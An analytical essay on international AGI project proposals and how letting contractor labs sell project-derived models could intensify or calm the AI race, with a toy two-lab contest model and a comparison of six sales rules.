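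The right to sell could lead contractor labs to race more or less. Which happens depends mostly on how much more a lab earns by finishing first than second, and on whether it can avoid the project's rules by developing a similar model privately.

### What the proposals would let contractors sell

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most concrete plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He wants a group of mostly democratic countries, led by the United States, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. His model is Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs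 perhaps three or ten times as large as the companies would otherwise attempt.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same note, includes a draft treaty that gives the project, rather than its contractors, all the intellectual property, including the models. Letting a company commercialize any of it would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 percent, could not approve this alone. Companies could buy non-voting shares that would pay them part of the project's profit. Anyone in a member country would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

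Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would give companies much more. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private firms that would train the most advanced models on a shared computing cluster. The partnership could then give the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests much the same arrangement. Belfield compares it to a central plant that enriches uranium for many power stations. Inspectors would check that the licensees did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into them.

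A European plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), ties commercial rights to how dangerous a model is. It proposes a public institution named after CERN, the physics laboratory that many countries fund together. The institution would release its early models openly. Once models became too dangerous for that, qualified companies could get the weights in return for helping to fund the research. For the most dangerous models, the institution would keep the weights and sell access itself. Companies could therefore do less with more capable models, which may be right for safety but gives the strongest companies a reason to stay outside the institution.

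Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes his version of a "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants companies and countries to build secure data centers first, then work together on safety, and only then combine their resources to develop more capable models. He favors some early commercial spinoffs because they would help the project keep its political support. But he calls commercialization a key question and leaves it as "an exercise to the reader".

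The strictest plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would make the consortium the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else could still make narrow AI for particular tasks, but could not train a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations. The gains would go to the member states, and the consortium's scientists would have to agree not to work on similar projects after they left. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 20 times MAGIC's limit but a fiftieth of what MacAskill would allow without approval.

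*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares an international laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". It cites Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs, as a precedent for how to run the international one. A company working under similar rules would presumably need clearance to take results out of the laboratory, let alone sell them.

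### How sales rights could keep labs racing

Training an advanced AI model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that this leads to "winner-take-most markets", and that investors are spending so heavily because they expect the leaders to stay ahead. If two contractors can both build on a project's model, the first to release a product may win most of the customers, and with them the revenue to develop its next product. The two labs would then still be racing each other, from a better starting point that public money had paid for.

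The pressure to release early would also continue. Belfield notes that companies have to answer to shareholders, keep up with competitors and avoid running out of cash. If a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to raise that by 20 percent, each extra month of testing would cost it about $830 million in sales.

New models can affect revenue quickly. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026 as demand for its newer models and business products increased, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also credits price cuts, and adds that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion while Anthropic hoped to go public at $1.4 trillion. A company that has to justify such a valuation will find it hard to tell investors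 that its next model is finished but waiting for a committee's decision.

A lab with both a public contract and a private business would probably assign its best people to its own next model, since it keeps all the revenue from that model. Those people could also quietly use what their colleagues had learned on the public project.

Labs could even start racing before the project begins. Under MacAskill's proposal, member countries would vote on which lab to hire, and every lab would probably spend its own money to look like the strongest candidate, as the defense contractors in Lichtenberg's study did. If governments announced that they would choose a contractor in two years, the period before the choice could become more dangerous.

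### How sales rights could calm the race

The main argument for sales rights is that the labs might not join without them. Belfield thinks companies are most likely to join willingly if they can profit. Buying them out would cost trillions of dollars, while seizing them would lead to long lawsuits and strong political opposition. Their employees receive much of their pay in shares. Technology companies also make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, so a government that stopped them from making money from AI could damage the whole stock market.

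A lab that stays outside the project also remains a competitor. It can keep its safety tests short and hire the project's staff. If it joins in exchange for sales rights, the project can set common testing rules and see what every participating lab is working on.

Sharing revenue could also help. The campaign proposal *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* would pay participating labs through revenue shares and long-term purchasing agreements. MacAskill's shares would have a similar effect, because a company that owned some would profit from the project whichever contractor made the breakthrough. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) recommends joint research partly because developers would compete less fiercely if they shared the gains, and because it would let each developer know what the others are doing. It also warns that joint research must comply with antitrust law.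 Brundage suspects that his project would need special permission from governments.

Brundage's case for pooling depends on one project being far enough ahead of the rest that it could slow down when a safety problem came up without being overtaken. He suggests that companies join in small steps so that none takes a big commercial risk. One might pledge 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go up to 3 percent. At those levels, however, the companies would still do nearly all their advanced work separately, so any easing of the race would come much later.

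Selling can also make companies more careful. A bank will not pay for a model that leaks its customers' data. MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. This is a fair point about faults that customers notice, but it is weaker for a model that behaves well in normal use and could still help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model.

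### A simple contest between two labs

A small model shows which sales rules matter most. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Two equally good labs compete to sell a new AI model, and the winner will earn $100 billion before development costs. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If both spend $25 billion, each has a 50 percent chance. Spending another $1 billion would raise a lab's chance to 26/51, or about 51 percent. The increase is worth about $980 million, slightly less than it costs. Spending $1 billion less would reduce the lab's expected earnings by about $1.02 billion, slightly more than it saves. Neither lab has a reason to change, so both stay at $25 billion.

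In general, each lab spends a quarter of the difference between what it gets for winning and what it gets for losing:

| Arrangement | Winner gets | Loser gets | Each lab spends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special rules | $100 billion | $0 | $25 billion |
| 30 percent levy on the winner | $70 billion | $0 | $17.5 billion |
| Each lab owns 20 percent of the other's earnings | $80 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion |
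| Loser gets a licence worth 60 percent of the prize | $100 billion | $60 billion | $10 billion |

The licence takes nothing from the winner, but it reduces spending more than the levy does because it makes losing less costly. The labs should like it too, since each can expect to make $70 billion on average after development costs, compared with $25 billion under no special rules and $17.5 billion under the levy.

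The last figure is too generous if the licensee takes customers away from the winner. Suppose the two labs divide a fixed $100 billion, and the loser earns 60 percent as much as the winner. The winner then gets $62.5 billion and the loser $37.5 billion. Each lab spends only $6.25 billion and averages $43.75 billion in profit, still much more than if the winner took everything.

The levy has a more serious problem if it covers only models derived from the project. A winning lab keeps $70 billion if it used one of those models, but the full $100 billion if it used an equally good private one. If private development costs no more, both labs move their spending to private models, and each spends $25 billion again. The government collects nothing, and the project cannot supervise the work. The labs would stay only if the project's computing and data made each dollar they spent roughly twice as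 effective.

A cost-type contract could intensify the race. If the government repaid half of whatever each lab spent, each would keep spending until its own half reached $25 billion, doubling its total spending to $50 billion. Adding contractors would also increase spending. With no special rules, four equal labs would spend $75 billion between them, compared with $50 billion for two.

The model treats all spending as racing, but spending more on testing could make a lab safer. Labs also compete for reasons other than money. Some lab leaders want to be first for the prestige, or because they do not trust their rivals with the technology, and a licence would not change those motives.

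### Why a project would have less leverage than the Air Force had

Contractors' new businesses depended heavily on the Air Force. SAGE brought in 80 percent of IBM's computing revenue in the early 1950s, and in 1955 the military could threaten to take all of Boeing's tankers before the airlines got any 707s. A public AI project, by contrast, would hire companies that already have very large private sales.

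In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is what a company would earn in a year if it kept selling at its recent pace. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic accounted for more than $65 billion of this by the end of July.

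The total has since grown to about $131 billion. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, according to a company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

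Anthropic takes in $81 billion a year, or about $222 million a day. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies were capped at $200 million each, less than Anthropic's sales in one day. For public money to make up 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, a public project would have to pay the company about $324 billion a year on top of its current sales. The European CERN for AI would have €30 billion to €35 billion for its first three years, or about €10 billion to €12 billion a year. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026).

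High revenue does not make the labs secure, though. Anthropic was profitable in that quarter on an adjusted basis, but OpenAI's adjusted losses widened, and it remains far from profitable (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). By the end of November, OpenAI's run rate had been flat for two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). A lab whose private sales had stalled would be more interested in a public contract.

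Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. That is more than its current revenue, so the company can hardly agree to stop selling. But a government project could offer to take over some of a lab's commitments, which would relieve the lab of its largest cost and give the project the computing it needed.

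Governments can also offer labs things that money cannot easily buy, such as faster permits for power plants and data centers and help guarding against foreign spies. They can restrict who gets advanced chips, too. These powers would therefore give a public project more bargaining power over the labs than its contract payments would.

The contest model predicts a fairly mild race when second place pays well. OpenAI is in second place with about 62 percent of Anthropic's revenue, yet few people would call the current race mild. This is probably because second place pays well only for a lab that stays close behind. OpenAI earned its share by releasing competitive models and cutting prices, and it could lose many of its customers if it skipped a generation. A guaranteed licence would still be valuable, because the lab would not have to keep racing to hold on to second place.

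### Six ways to limit or share sales

The main options differ in how they affect the race and in how labs could get around them:

| Rule | Effect on the race | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sales | No commercial prize for project results | Labs stay out, or favor their private models |
| Delayed sales | More time for testing | Labs may still rush to finish first |
| Equal licences for all contractors | Second place costs much less | Labs may leave the hard work to one another |
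| Royalties | Winning is worth less | Private models may owe nothing |
| Limits by use | Labs stay out of the riskiest markets | Customers can use a general model for almost anything |
| Cap on private training | No private route around the rules | A fixed cap weakens as methods improve |

A ban on sales works in MAGIC because no one else may develop advanced AI and the staff cannot take similar jobs afterwards. Without those restrictions, a ban would probably be a poor choice for labs with large private businesses. They would treat the government project as a distraction and keep racing with the models they could still sell. The government could hire a nonprofit with no products, as the Air Force did with SDC, but the strongest AI developers are companies.

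The United States has already moved toward a mild form of delayed sales. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. A month would leave time for some tests, but probably not for fixing a serious fault.

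How a project counts the delay matters as much as its length. If each lab may sell its product six months after finishing it, the first to finish is still the first to sell. If all the contractors may start selling on the same date, they have less reason to hurry, although a lab may use the extra time to make its product better than the others'. A long delay also makes private models more attractive, because customers will not wait a year for a project-derived model if a private one is available now.

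Equal licences do the most to reduce the gap between first and second. Every contractor would get the project's best model on the same terms, and according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, companies in this position would compete in other ways. They might offer better service, or versions for hospitals and engineers. But a lab has less reason to work hard on a model its rivals will receive anyway, so the project would have to pay properly for the work instead of relying on the hope of later sales to motivate labs. It would also have to secure the weights at every licensee, since one careless company could leak the model they all share.

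Companies that did not win a contract should also be able to buy the licences. Otherwise the labs will race to win the contract itself.

Royalties raise money and are easier to defend to taxpayers, but as the contest shows, a royalty on project-derived models alone creates an incentive to switch to other models. A tax on every advanced model would remove that incentive, but it would also fall on companies that had received nothing from the project, making it more a tax on the industry than a payment for public research.

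Limits by use are meant to restrict dangerous applications rather than contractors' revenue. A project could let contractors sell a model for drug discovery but not for automating AI research, which might speed up the race. MacAskill's draft treaty includes a version of this for private models, under which developers who trained above the treaty's training limit would have to accept oversight to show that they were not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. But the skills overlap, so a model that is very good at ordinary programming will be useful for AI research even if its licence forbids that use.

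Only a cap on private training would directly address side projects. MacAskill and MAGIC would set one by law. Belfield would get a similar result without a ban by having chip makers sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Companies that wanted to develop the most advanced models would have to do so within the partnership, and they could buy the older chips once it had moved on to the next generation.

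Any cap needs regular revision. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a run of 10²⁷ operations can do after three years what takes 8 × 10²⁷ now. MAGIC proposes lowering its limit over time for this reason. But each reduction would affect more companies, including some that were never near the frontier, and political resistance would grow.

Combining a cap with equal licences looks like the best option. The cap stops labs from turning to private models instead, and the licences give them something to sell in return. MacAskill proposes the cap, but his treaty leaves commercial licences to a later vote, so a lab would have to give up its most advanced private work without knowing what it would get. Belfield offers the licences and would add the restriction gradually, after a pilot project had worked. That order seems more likely to win the labs over, although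 it leaves them free to race in the meantime.

The combination also concentrates power. Belfield acknowledges that it might reduce the leading projects from perhaps four to one, which could stifle different approaches and would need strong outside scrutiny. If that one project made a bad technical choice, every licensee would inherit it.

### Rivals outside the project

Rules for contractors do not bind other labs, so a levy that looks like a way to slow the race can mostly help a lab that does not pay it. Suppose one of the two labs in the contest is in a country outside the project and pays no levy. The lab inside pays 30 percent and cuts its spending from $25 billion to about $17 billion. The outside lab cuts its spending only to about $24 billion, and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 59 percent.

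The project can move slowly and stay ahead only if it has a large lead. Abecassis and colleagues noted in 2025 that some models with openly available weights were about three months behind the best closed ones in certain abilities. With a lead that short, a project that paused for six months would fall behind.

Most of the proposals would keep outsiders behind by restricting their access to chips. Belfield would continue American limits on China's access to advanced chips, and MAGIC would restrict exports to countries that did not sign or did not comply. Brundage would also divide the project's technical secrets among separate teams, so that one defector could not take them all to a rival. He admits that controls on computing may weaken, because China is building its own supply chain.

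MacAskill would also reward countries that agreed not to train advanced models on their own. They could buy access to the project's models and would receive part of its profit, with 10 percent of the shares reserved for them. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. These terms give smaller countries a good reason to cooperate, but are less likely to persuade China, which has a large home market and would be asked to depend on a project in which the United States held most of the votes.

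Allies may not accept that dependence either. Abecassis and colleagues want countries other than the United States and China to build their own advanced AI together. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) go further in *Airbus for AI*, proposing a joint public company that would sell its models. They argue that research consortia, including CERN-style ones, have the wrong incentives for making products people want. If they are right, a public project that takes sales seriously may be more useful to its members, but it would also be one more competitor, much as Airbus gave airlines a choice without making Boeing less competitive.

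Some people want the public project itself to race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to" AGI. The government would press for speed in such a program, so taking away the contractors' right to sell would do little to slow them.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States share a laboratory with China, its main rival, so that both governments have a stake in the same results. Belfield considers this unlikely because including an adversary would create too great a risk of espionage. That risk is real, but the two governments would have less to steal from each other if they shared a laboratory.

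A narrower agreement, covering testing but not who may sell what afterwards, may be easier to reach. According to GCSP, the strongest point of agreement between the United States and China is that developers should test advanced models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. If both countries required the same minimum testing period, a lab in either one could take that time without losing ground to labs in the other.
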